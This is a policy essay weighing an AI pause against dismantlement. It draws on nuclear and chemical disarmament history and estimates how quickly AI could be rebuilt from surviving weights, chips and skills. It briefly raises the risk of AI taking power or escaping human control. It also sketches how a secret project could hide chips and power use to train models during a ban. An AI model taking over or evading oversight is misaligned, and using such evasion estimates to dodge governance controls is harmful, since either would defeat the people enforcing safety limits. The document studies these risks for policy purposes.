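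This argument works well for lost jobs and misinformation, the kinds of harm Gans has in mind, but poorly for AI that might take power, because the first clear evidence of that danger could be the takeover itself.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In hindsight, they judge the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments to have been premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. This is some evidence for learning by doing, but people would have seen the same thing if the danger began only at a higher level of ability.

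Their own proposal is a speed limit on how far developers can scale up AI in each period, which a regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that this gives the best worst-case result, whatever the developer privately knows and however willing it is to take risks. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later, so it would work without a commitment device. However, the proof assumes that the regulator's goals never change, and a successor who cared less about the danger would set a different limit. The model also assumes that the level of technology can never go down, so it does not cover dismantlement.

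Dismantlement could make learning harder than a pause would. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure based on forecasters' judgement, not measurement. If the company does safety research first, then resumes development while using its spare computing power for safety, the chance falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

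These results depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Under the main scenario's assumptions, a company that used all its chips for safety research would take 2.9 months to halve the danger, or twice as long if the research were half as productive. A world that had scrapped its chips and deleted its models could still do theoretical work, but not this kind of research. People might then wait fifty years and learn little about whether AI was safe.

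### Whether building can be undone

The example above also assumes that a dangerous system causes a loss of 400 whatever people do after building it. If they could shut it down after losing 50, building now would be worth 70, the same as waiting. If they could shut it down after losing 20, building now would be better. The case for waiting therefore depends on how much damage a system could do before people stopped it, and on whether they would be willing to stop it.

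People may become less willing to give up AI as it improves. According to *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, AI as capable as a person would be so valuable that its owners would be very tempted to keep going. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn about AI's dangers by building it, because the systems that reveal most about those dangers are likely to be the hardest to give up.

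A ban can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change, where acting early may waste money that can't be recovered and acting late allows irreversible warming. During a long ban on AI, engineers would retire without passing on their skills, and some people would die of diseases that AI might have cured. The theory favours whichever choice keeps more options open, and a very long ban may keep fewer open than its supporters expect.

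### What delay costs

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, has tried to quantify the downside of delaying superintelligence in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He puts the annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%, and an average person's annual risk of dying at about 0.75%. Assuming safe superintelligence would remove these risks, delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on whether one is considering civilisation or the people alive now.

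Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy for the first few years, but perhaps not for decades. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of delay would reduce the risk by 2 percentage points. After ten years, another year would reduce it by only 0.7 points, which is less than the average person's annual risk of dying, and after 29 years, by less than 0.1 points. On these assumptions, even someone who cared only about the survival of civilisation would want to stop waiting after about three decades.

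This calculation unrealistically assumes that the rest of the world stays the same. Carlsmith worries that existing AI models could make biological weapons easier to produce, making each year of waiting more dangerous than the last. Gan separates the risk of running a model, which grows with every month of use, from the risk of moving to a stronger one. A pause removes only the second risk, while dismantlement would remove both. Rivals may also keep building, and Gan's scenario allows only twelve months of delay because forecasters estimate that a rival country would catch up in about a year if the leader stopped.

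### Securing the means to stop

One response to this uncertainty is to secure the ability to stop before deciding whether to use it. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", which would include ways to track chips, inspect data centres and enforce limits. He argues that safety research takes time, and that people will lose control of AI if they need more time than they have and cannot slow it down. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar case to Canadian members of parliament. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he told them that building an off-switch would mean having the technical, institutional and legal capability to restrict AI if the political will appeared, not shutting down all AI development.

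An ability to stop AI is easier to defend than a ban, because people who disagree about the danger can still agree that it would be useful. It also avoids most of the downsides of delay.

Holding back from building superintelligence might be less difficult than many people assume. Carlsmith imagines two rival countries deciding whether to build it. The risk of human extinction is 50% if the first country builds it, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the first country expects its rival to race, it has good reason to race too. But if it expects its rival to hold back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so it may well prefer to hold back as well. A ban between two such countries could be unlikely to collapse in any given year, as long as both remained afraid. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that did not believe in the danger might race anyway.

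Carlsmith is much less confident that restraint could last. He cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. Inspectors can find large data centres but would struggle to find a few dozen researchers improving algorithms in private. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably sure of holding AI back for a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer, but that secret progress on algorithms may make a pause of several decades impossible.

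It could also be hard to lift an international ban safely. A national regulator can read a company's secret plans and approve them without telling its competitors. An international inspector might pass such secrets to a rival state, so governments would be reluctant to share what the inspector needed to see. States could therefore find it easier to agree on stopping than on starting again, which would make q low. Carlsmith also warns against keeping a ban in place until there is a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus, since other dangers accumulate in the meantime.

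He worries most that restraint would concentrate power. A body strong enough to stop the United States and China from building AI might be strong enough to abuse its power, especially if one country ran it and used its own AI to enforce the rules. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian states. He suggests spreading oversight across several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. The expiry date would protect people from the enforcers, but it would also give opponents of the ban a fixed date to try to end it.

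Carlsmith thinks deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that in practice nobody will have the choice, because restraint will be too imperfect. The second claim is stronger against a pause than against dismantlement. He expects algorithms to improve more slowly if there are fewer researchers and fewer chips for their experiments, and dismantlement would remove far more of both. But to be confident that nobody was still developing AI in secret, governments would need the kind of surveillance he finds more frightening than controls on chips.

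## What has nuclear disarmament shown about making dismantlement irreversible?

Governments have been trying since the 1990s to dismantle nuclear weapons in ways that would be hard to undo. A world that had given up advanced AI would have a similar problem, because people would still know that the technology works and roughly how to build it.

### How irreversibility became a principle

In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin set up a joint programme to keep fissile material from scrapped American and Russian warheads out of new ones. Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium whose atoms split in a nuclear explosion, and producing it usually takes far more money and labour than designing the bomb. According to *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025), a study for the Vienna Center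 for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Russia ended the talks in late 1995, largely because it did not want to open its warhead stocks to checks.

Russia and the United States found it easier to agree about nuclear material. Under a 1993 deal, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations. In 2000 each side agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, but they argued over which methods were irreversible and never settled on one.

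The same year, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament. Under this treaty, most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, and five nuclear powers have promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The fifth step was to apply a "principle of irreversibility" to disarmament and other arms reductions. Members repeated the commitment in 2010 but did not define irreversibility either time.

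Switzerland then paid for two studies of the question, and Britain and Norway funded further research in the early 2020s. Officials and researchers discussed it at four meetings between 2022 and 2025 at Wilton Park, a British conference centre. The political scientist Nick Ritchie, whose *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) came out of this work, accepts as valid the criticism that Britain may have been trying to look as though it was doing something. By then most of the researchers had given up on absolute irreversibility and were asking how much irreversibility would be enough.

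### A scale of difficulty

One of the Swiss-funded studies, *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011), measures irreversibility by how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. A country that has dismantled its weapons can always build new ones with enough money and political will, so the study suggests calling it "unarmed" instead of "disarmed".

At the bottom of the scale, a country takes its warheads apart but keeps the parts. It moves up by destroying the pits (the shaped cores of fissile material inside warheads) and getting rid of its other fissile material. Further up, it closes or converts the plants that assemble warheads, make pits, enrich uranium and extract plutonium. At the top, it gives up its entire nuclear infrastructure, including power stations. Cliff and colleagues treat inspection separately, because inspectors can deter a country from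 rearming but can't physically stop it.

Mayhew and colleagues estimate how much some of these steps contribute, counting a country as rearmed once it has made ten weapons.

| Step | Effect on irreversibility | What rearming would take |
|---|---|---|
| Take warheads off missiles and aircraft | Limited | Putting them back, which satellites might detect |
| Store warheads or pits under monitoring | Limited | Removing them from storage, which inspectors would notice |
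| Destroy the pits | Moderate | Months to a year, if a pit factory is still working |
| Stop making pits | Moderate | Extra months or years to restart production |
| Destroy the pit factories | Significant | Several years |

These are untested expert judgements, but the pattern is plausible. Destroying weapons does fairly little to make disarmament irreversible while the factories that made them are intact. Deleting AI models but keeping the chips would rank near the bottom of a similar scale, because developers could use the chips to train replacements.

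The steps that would give the most confidence are often the hardest to agree on. If a country had no plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, inspectors would have less to check and could more easily spot an attempt to rebuild. But nuclear power would eventually end without these plants, and many developing countries would refuse to give it up.

Closer inspection also gives more confidence, but nuclear powers don't want foreigners to see how their bombs work. American and Russian engineers partly solved this problem with equipment that measures radiation from a closed container and shows only whether it holds more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium. The two governments then struggled to agree on how to prove that nobody had tampered with the equipment.

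Inspection may also have to continue long after the weapons have been destroyed. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles within about three years. Inspections continued for another ten years and then stopped, partly to save money. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Although the old missiles had been destroyed, both countries were then free to build new ones.

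### Could people forget how to build a bomb?

Closing a weapons factory doesn't remove what its staff know. But the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that much of this knowledge is tacit, so it would disappear if a generation of designers died without training successors. Later engineers would then have to partly reinvent the bomb, even if they had all the equations, drawings and computer programs.

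The evidence for this, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), begins with the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bombs. By 1943, physicists understood the basic theory so well that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, thought a bomb would be easy to put together once they had the plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory at Los Alamos provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff.

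Much of the unexpected work was engineering. The plutonium bomb worked by implosion, in which explosives crush a core from all sides at once. Los Alamos had to learn to cast these explosives in precise shapes without cracks or bubbles, and in eighteen months it supplied more than 20,000 castings for tests.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers had programs of up to a million lines of code and some of the world's fastest computers, but still thought a prediction of a bomb's explosive power was pretty good if it came within 25%. New designers needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully competent. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook and found it impossible. By one estimate from the interviews, the country had only about fifty good designers.

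Other countries' experience suggests that copying a bomb isn't simple either.

| Country | Start of programme | First test | Years taken | Help from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known help with design |
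| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Limited Soviet help |

The Soviet team set out to copy the American plutonium bomb, using a diagram and description from the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Yuli Khariton, who led the team, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said they had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The British had scientists who had helped build the original bomb, but they still couldn't cast the explosives accurately and had to fill the gaps with adhesive tape.

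Modern equipment doesn't seem to make up entirely for a shortage of skilled staff. Iraq bought furnaces, high-speed cameras and other specialised machines from Western companies, but had not built a bomb by 1991, after about fifteen years of work. It had too few skilled people, although an Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981 had also set it back.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. All the countries in the table had to produce fissile material as well as design a bomb, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The first Soviet, British, French and Chinese tests all worked, which is surprising if the skills are hard to acquire. The American designers also had a reason to stress the importance of experience, because a ban on nuclear testing threatened their work. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge these problems, and add that engineers could learn some of the skills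 in the nuclear power industry and that a crude bomb might need less skill than the sophisticated weapons their interviewees designed.

An experiment in the 1960s also counts against a strong version of their claim. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design a bomb using only unclassified information. They succeeded, which suggests that capable physicists can work out a basic design without help from experienced designers. But the three never had to build the bomb, so the experiment did not test skills such as casting explosives and machining plutonium.

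The most defensible version of the argument is therefore that lost skills would slow rearmament. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction. A country that had to relearn these skills and produce new fissile material might take so long that foreign intelligence agencies would discover the effort before it succeeded.

### Taking apart a whole system

Skilled people also need facilities, materials and a reason to do the work. Ritchie describes a nuclear weapons programme as a system of materials, skills, institutions and "meanings", which are beliefs about what the weapons are for and why a country should have them. Dismantlement becomes harder to reverse as these parts disappear and the connections between them break.

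He borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, people stop making or using a technology, but the equipment and skills survive, so they can start again fairly easily. In strong decline, the equipment is gone and the people who knew how to use it have retired or died. A ban that put AI chips in warehouses and moved engineers to related jobs would produce only weak decline.

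No established nuclear power has disarmed, so Ritchie looks at what happened in the United States after the Cold War. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons once the Soviet Union collapsed, and ambitious officers looked for careers elsewhere. The government closed the Rocky Flats plant, which made plutonium pits, and officials estimated that replacing its production would take at least twelve years. Safety violations shut down uranium processing at another plant for several years. The country had not decided to disarm and still had thousands of warheads, but its ability to make new ones was deteriorating.

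The United States' ability to test nuclear weapons declined even though the government was trying to preserve it. The country carried out its last explosive test in 1992. From 1993, presidential policy required it to be able to test again within two to three years, so staff held exercises and kept a list of retired experts. A 2021 review by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory found that the test teams had long since dispersed and that much of the equipment had fallen into disuse. It quoted a former Los Alamos official who thought testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

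He may have been too pessimistic. In 2017 the US energy department thought it could carry out a simple test in six to ten months if it waived some usual procedures. It expected a test with full scientific instruments to take two to three years, and a test for a new type of weapon to take five. What a country can do after a long break therefore depends on how much quality and safety it will sacrifice, and a government that felt threatened might sacrifice a lot.

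The US government eventually spent heavily on its laboratories to stop the wider decline. This is evidence that a weapons system can deteriorate through neglect, but also that a determined government can repair it if it acts early enough. Ritchie concludes that a disarmed country would struggle to keep a weapons programme in reserve for decades, because fewer and fewer people would want to pay for it or work in it.

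He also thinks that stigma can make a return to the weapons less likely. Britain, for example, could physically reintroduce slavery, but only after enormous changes in what its people found acceptable. If people came to see nuclear weapons the same way, leaders might not want to rebuild them even if they could. But this protection is hard to measure, and a frightened public might abandon it quickly.

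### Building it again

Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, thinks the idea of irreversibility is a mistake. In *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* (2024), he argues that if people could build nuclear weapons from scratch once, they could do it again. It would be "vastly easier" the second time, he says, because everyone would know it was possible and many people would understand the basics.

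MacKenzie and Spinardi agree with part of this. The American bombs of 1945 convinced Soviet leaders that a large programme would be worth the money. An official American report published that year revealed which materials worked, so Soviet scientists had fewer routes to explore. They still took longer than the Americans. Pakistan reportedly received a tested design from China, but needed several years to master implosion. So knowing that something can be built makes people much more willing to try, but they may take a long time to succeed.

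Ford also denies that irreversible disarmament would always be desirable. He thinks countries build nuclear weapons because they feel they need them, and that giving up the option to rearm would be madness while they might still face threats to their survival. After the Cold War, the United States kept some retired warheads in storage in case relations with Russia worsened. Ford argues that without this reserve, the United States would have cut its deployed forces much more slowly. He suspects that Russia and China have been keener to expand their arsenals because the United States would struggle to build many new weapons.

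The reserve is a good example of a reversible step that helped disarmament, but it insured a country that was keeping a large arsenal anyway. Some writers have wanted to rely on the ability to rearm in a world with no nuclear weapons. In *The Abolition* (1984), Jonathan Schell proposed that former nuclear powers should deter one another by staying able to rebuild their arsenals. Ford doubts this would work, since a crisis could set off a race to rearm. Mayhew and colleagues nevertheless think the strongest sanction against a country that broke a disarmament treaty would be the prospect of others rearming too.

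Sealed copies of AI models could be a similar kind of insurance. Governments might be more willing to stop using advanced AI if they knew they could restore it in an emergency. But unlike warheads, model weights don't deteriorate without skilled maintenance, so the copies could be easy to reactivate long after the engineers had gone.

### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It began its programme in 1971, had its first weapon by 1979 and had built six by the end of the 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme soon after taking office in 1989. South Africa had dismantled the weapons by the time it joined the NPT in July 1991, and de Klerk publicly disclosed them in March 1993.

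South Africa's government destroyed the bombs' non-nuclear parts, most of the design documents and some of the software. It decommissioned the weapons facilities and either destroyed their specialised equipment or converted it to peaceful uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, got unusually free access to the sites. By 1995 it had found no sign that South Africa had left material undeclared or continued the programme.

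South Africa kept its highly enriched uranium, under the agency's inspection, as well as its nuclear power station and the people who had built the bombs. Mayhew and colleagues describe how 16 former weapons staff threatened to sell secrets, although they later admitted they were bluffing to get better retirement terms. The United States had a similar worry about Soviet weapons scientists and paid for research centres to give them civilian work.

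South African disarmament was therefore some way from the top of the scale. The country still had its uranium, the hardest material to produce, and its bomb design was fairly simple. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that South Africa had to some extent taken short cuts to a crude bomb. To rearm, a government would have had to withdraw the uranium from inspection, but would not have had to start from nothing.

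Political change probably did more than dismantlement to keep South Africa disarmed. Ford points out that white minority rule was ending and that the communist threat that had worried the country's leaders was gone. The government elected in 1994 had no reason to want the bombs back.

South Africa has been without nuclear weapons for about 35 years. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that disarmament can last for the much longer periods that lock-in would require, because even an arrangement with a 2% chance of failing each year would last 35 years about half the time.

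### Ukraine and Libya

Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union collapsed. In December 1994 it joined the NPT, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised in Budapest to respect its borders. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

Many people now think Ukraine was wrong to give up its nuclear weapons, and Ford says the country might be forgiven for some ambivalence. But he points out that Ukraine could not at the time maintain the warheads or use them effectively. It might have acquired these abilities eventually, at great cost and against opposition from Moscow and Washington, so nobody can be sure that keeping the weapons would have prevented Russia's invasion.

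Ukraine's experience also shows that a country can want to rearm without being able to. It has nuclear power stations but no industrial plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, so it could not quickly build a bomb even if its leaders decided it needed one. Physical barriers matter most when a country has lost faith in the promises that persuaded it to disarm.

Libya gave up much less, because its nuclear programme was still far from producing a bomb when its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to abandon it in December 2003. The United States removed much of the equipment. In 2011 rebels overthrew Gaddafi with the help of NATO aircraft, and they killed him that October. North Korea's government had already called the disarmament deal a trick to leave Libya defenceless, and it has continued to cite Libya as a reason to keep its own weapons.

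Gaddafi might not have had a usable weapon by 2011 even if he had continued the programme. But other governments noticed that he had disarmed and then fallen, as they later noticed the invasion of Ukraine. Broken or disappointing promises can therefore make disarmament less durable in other countries, even if the country that disarmed never reverses its decision. The same could happen with AI if a country gave up its most advanced systems and was then attacked by a rival that had secretly kept some.

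### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, goes further than any nuclear treaty has in practice. Members have to declare their chemical weapons, destroy them under international inspection, and destroy or convert the plants that made them. Inspectors can also visit ordinary chemical factories. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles, which had totalled about 72,000 tonnes worldwide.

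Countries that distrust one another can therefore destroy a whole category of declared weapons, although it took them 26 years. But chemical weapons are much easier to make again than nuclear ones. The chemistry is well known, many of the ingredients have civilian uses, and none takes a vast industrial effort to produce, as fissile material does. The ban has to rely more on inspection and on the stigma that Ritchie describes. He includes chemical warfare among the practices that a country like Britain would find very hard to make acceptable again.

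These protections have not stopped every government. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later found that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. Other members condemned the attacks, and most kept to the ban. It probably helped that chemical weapons are not very useful against well-equipped armies, so most governments could easily do without them.

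## How quickly could AI be rebuilt after it was dismantled?

Reconstitution time is how long an actor would need to regain a capability it had given up. For nuclear weapons, expert estimates range from months to several years, depending mostly on which factories remain. Nobody has dismantled advanced AI, so estimates for it have to start from what rebuilders would need, which is either a surviving copy of a model or the chips, methods and skilled people to train a new one. Some of these would take years to replace, while losing others would cause little delay.

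### Copies of the weights

The quickest way to restore advanced AI is to run a stored copy of an existing model, which takes hours or days if suitable chips are available. Deleting weights therefore delays a return to advanced AI only if nobody has kept a copy.

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet, so they can withdraw these closed models almost at once. In June 2026 a US export order required Anthropic to stop serving its model Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). But withdrawing a model doesn't destroy its weights, so a company can bring it back just as quickly.

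Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are much harder to withdraw. Users can copy them and run them on private machines, which the UK's AI Security Institute calls "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. By March 2026 people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 942 million times and Meta's Llama models 476 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, @IT reports. Many were probably repeat or automatic downloads, so there are fewer copies than that. But even if only 100,000 people had a copy of a banned model, and the authorities had a 99.99% chance of destroying each one, about ten copies would probably survive. The chance of destroying them all would be about 1 in 22,000.

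The open-weight models that survived would not be far behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the benchmark scores of open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind, though some of the scores come from only a few tests.

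If governments destroyed every closed model but missed the open ones, they would set the world back roughly three to seven months. The setback might be larger. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

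The gap may also grow. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. The United States has made it harder for these companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and American developers have made it harder to train new models on their models' outputs. Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as a result, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware.

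But a model nine months out of date can still be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each and without human help.

Running the strongest open models is harder than storing them. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same family as K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, so it would fit on an ordinary hard drive. But one recommended set-up for running it uses at least 64 AI chips, and another needs at least eight of Nvidia's powerful GB300s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points lower than the top open model on a widely used index. Governments that removed the chips could therefore prevent the strongest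 models from being run, even if they missed the files.

This protection might weaken with time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running AI at a fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of five to ten every year. But a stored model doesn't get smaller with age, so prices would keep falling during a ban only if somebody trained more efficient models, wrote better software or made better chips.

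### Chips and the factories that make them

By January 2026, the world had AI computing power equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports a similar figure from Stanford University's AI Index, 17.1 million for early 2026. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues wrote in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world was on course to have about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times as many as in August 2026, when they were writing.

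Most of these chips would be easy to find. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That leaves 29%, or about 5 million H100-equivalents, with everyone else.

A search would have to be extremely thorough to prevent anyone from training a new model. The time that a training run takes is

C / (N × s × u)

where C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, s the top speed of each chip and u the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Suppose governments destroy 99.9% of the world's AI chips and one secret project collects the rest, about 17,000 H100-equivalents. If these run at 40% of their top speed, the project could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size of the biggest runs of 2025, in about six months. The computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020,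 according to Epoch AI (2026), so matching a leading model from 2026 might take a little over two years. To make even the smaller run last ten years, governments would have to leave the project with fewer than 800 chips, or about 1 in 22,000 of the world's stock.

Outsiders can't count chips nearly that accurately. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, two writers at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, separately estimated China's stock in April 2026. One added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much computing China's AI services needed, and got about 2.8 million. The estimates are close, but the difference of about 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month.

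The estimates may also agree partly by luck. The second assumes that China uses 20% of its chips at any given moment, but ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% reasonable. The same method gives 5.6 million chips at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Inspectors with access to sales records and data centres should be able to make a much better estimate, but they would still have to find chips that smugglers had kept out of the records.

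A secret project would also have to hide its power use and cope with chip failures. Business Today reports that AI data centres used about 29.6 gigawatts of power in late 2025. At that rate, 0.1% of the world's AI chips would need about 30 megawatts, roughly as much as 25,000 American homes, which electricity companies might notice. If a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year and the project couldn't replace them, 17,000 would fall to about 6,000 after ten years and 700 after thirty. Chips in storage would probably last longer.

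Stopping replacements means closing the factories, which are much easier to find. Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, including TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the processors, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, which make the memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor very quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor together. The supply of processors did not limit production. Closing the memory or packaging plants could therefore halt production of today's AI chips even if the processor factories stayed open to make chips for phones and laptops.

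A plant for advanced chips takes several years to build. TSMC started building its first one in Arizona in 2021 and began mass production there in late 2024. TSMC had experience, working suppliers and help from the US government. Rebuilders whose suppliers had also closed would probably take longer, although a government at war might save some time by tolerating more waste and defective chips.

Removing the companies that make the factories' equipment would add time. ASML delivered its first prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to research centres in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with the technology only around 2019. A second attempt should be faster, because engineers would know which design worked. Rebuilders could also do without these machines at first, as TSMC did when it made Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. The A100 has about a third of the H100's top speed,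 so a project using A100s would need roughly three times as many chips to finish in the same time.

Rebuilders would also need data centres to house the chips. Developers can build gigawatt-scale ones in about two years, according to Epoch AI, and could do so while the chip plant was being built.

### Methods and skills

People would still know a great deal about how to train a model. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, it also published a technical report and some of the software it uses to run models efficiently on many chips, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Engineers could start from material like this instead of rediscovering everything.

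But developers usually keep some of the recipe secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included a full account of its training data. Rebuilders would have to work out again which text to collect, what to throw away and how much of each kind to use. They could do much of this by trial and error on small models, though a mixture that works well for those may not work for a large one.

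Existing models make catching up much easier. According to an analysis by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, American developers should be about 13 months ahead of Chinese developers because they have 16 times as much computing power for training. Chinese developers close about half of that gap by distilling American models (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). Rebuilders could do the same with a single good open-weight model. If no capable models were left, they would have to work without distillation and without AI to help them write code.

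Some of the remaining know-how is tacit. Engineers learn from experience how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months, and how to tell a harmless fluctuation from the first sign that a run is failing. Shortly after dismantlement, a government could hire enough people with this experience. After a 50-year ban, even an engineer who was 30 when it began would be 80, so almost nobody of working age would have first-hand experience.

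This loss would probably matter less for AI than for nuclear weapons, whose design depended on a few dozen experts. At least ten companies have trained models at or near the frontier, so the skills are spread across several countries. Beginners can also train a small model in an afternoon and see what went wrong, whereas bomb designers could seldom test their work.

The original development of modern AI gives a rough upper limit on how long relearning would take. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, in 2017. Developers took nine years to get from there to the 2026 frontier, and spent part of that time on failed ideas and on waiting for bigger data centres. A later generation with the papers and enough chips would probably need only a few years.

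### The falling cost of a second attempt

Rebuilding also tends to get cheaper the longer people wait. If the cost of training a model of fixed ability starts at C and halves every d years, then after t years it is

C / 2^(t/d)

If the cost halves every year, a $1 billion training run costs about $1 million after ten years, because ten halvings divide the cost by 1,024.

Recent progress has been even faster. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Better algorithms and data reduce costs further, and the technology site Aigazine reports two estimates from 2025. Ho and colleagues estimated that training becomes three to eight times more efficient each year, and Scher estimated a gain of about ten times, with a great deal of uncertainty. Multiplied together, the chip and algorithm figures suggest that costs fall by a factor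 of 4.5 to 15 a year. At those rates, the $1 billion run would cost $1 million after about two and a half to five years.

A ban would slow progress in both algorithms and chips. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on large numbers of chips, and chips have become cheaper partly because companies spend so much on improving them. If governments closed the laboratories and factories, both kinds of progress might almost stop. Nobody knows how much progress would slow, so it is worth comparing several rates.

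| How often the cost halves | Cost after 10 years | Cost after 30 years | Time until it reaches $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | $1 million | $1 | 10 years |
| Every 3 years | $99 million | $1 million | 30 years |
| Every 10 years | $500 million | $125 million | 100 years |
| Never | $1 billion | $1 billion | Never |

The $1 figure is absurd, which shows that costs can't keep halving forever. Halving every three years is more believable over several decades, since the general price of computing has fallen at about that rate since 1945. A ban on AI that left the ordinary computer industry alone might do little to slow that decline.

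A ban could also make chips more expensive immediately, because anyone who wanted to train a model would have to buy them illegally or make them. But even a tenfold increase in costs would delay rebuilding for only a limited time. If costs then halved every year, they would return to their original level in a little over three years. If they halved every three years, it would take about ten years, and if they halved every ten, about 33.

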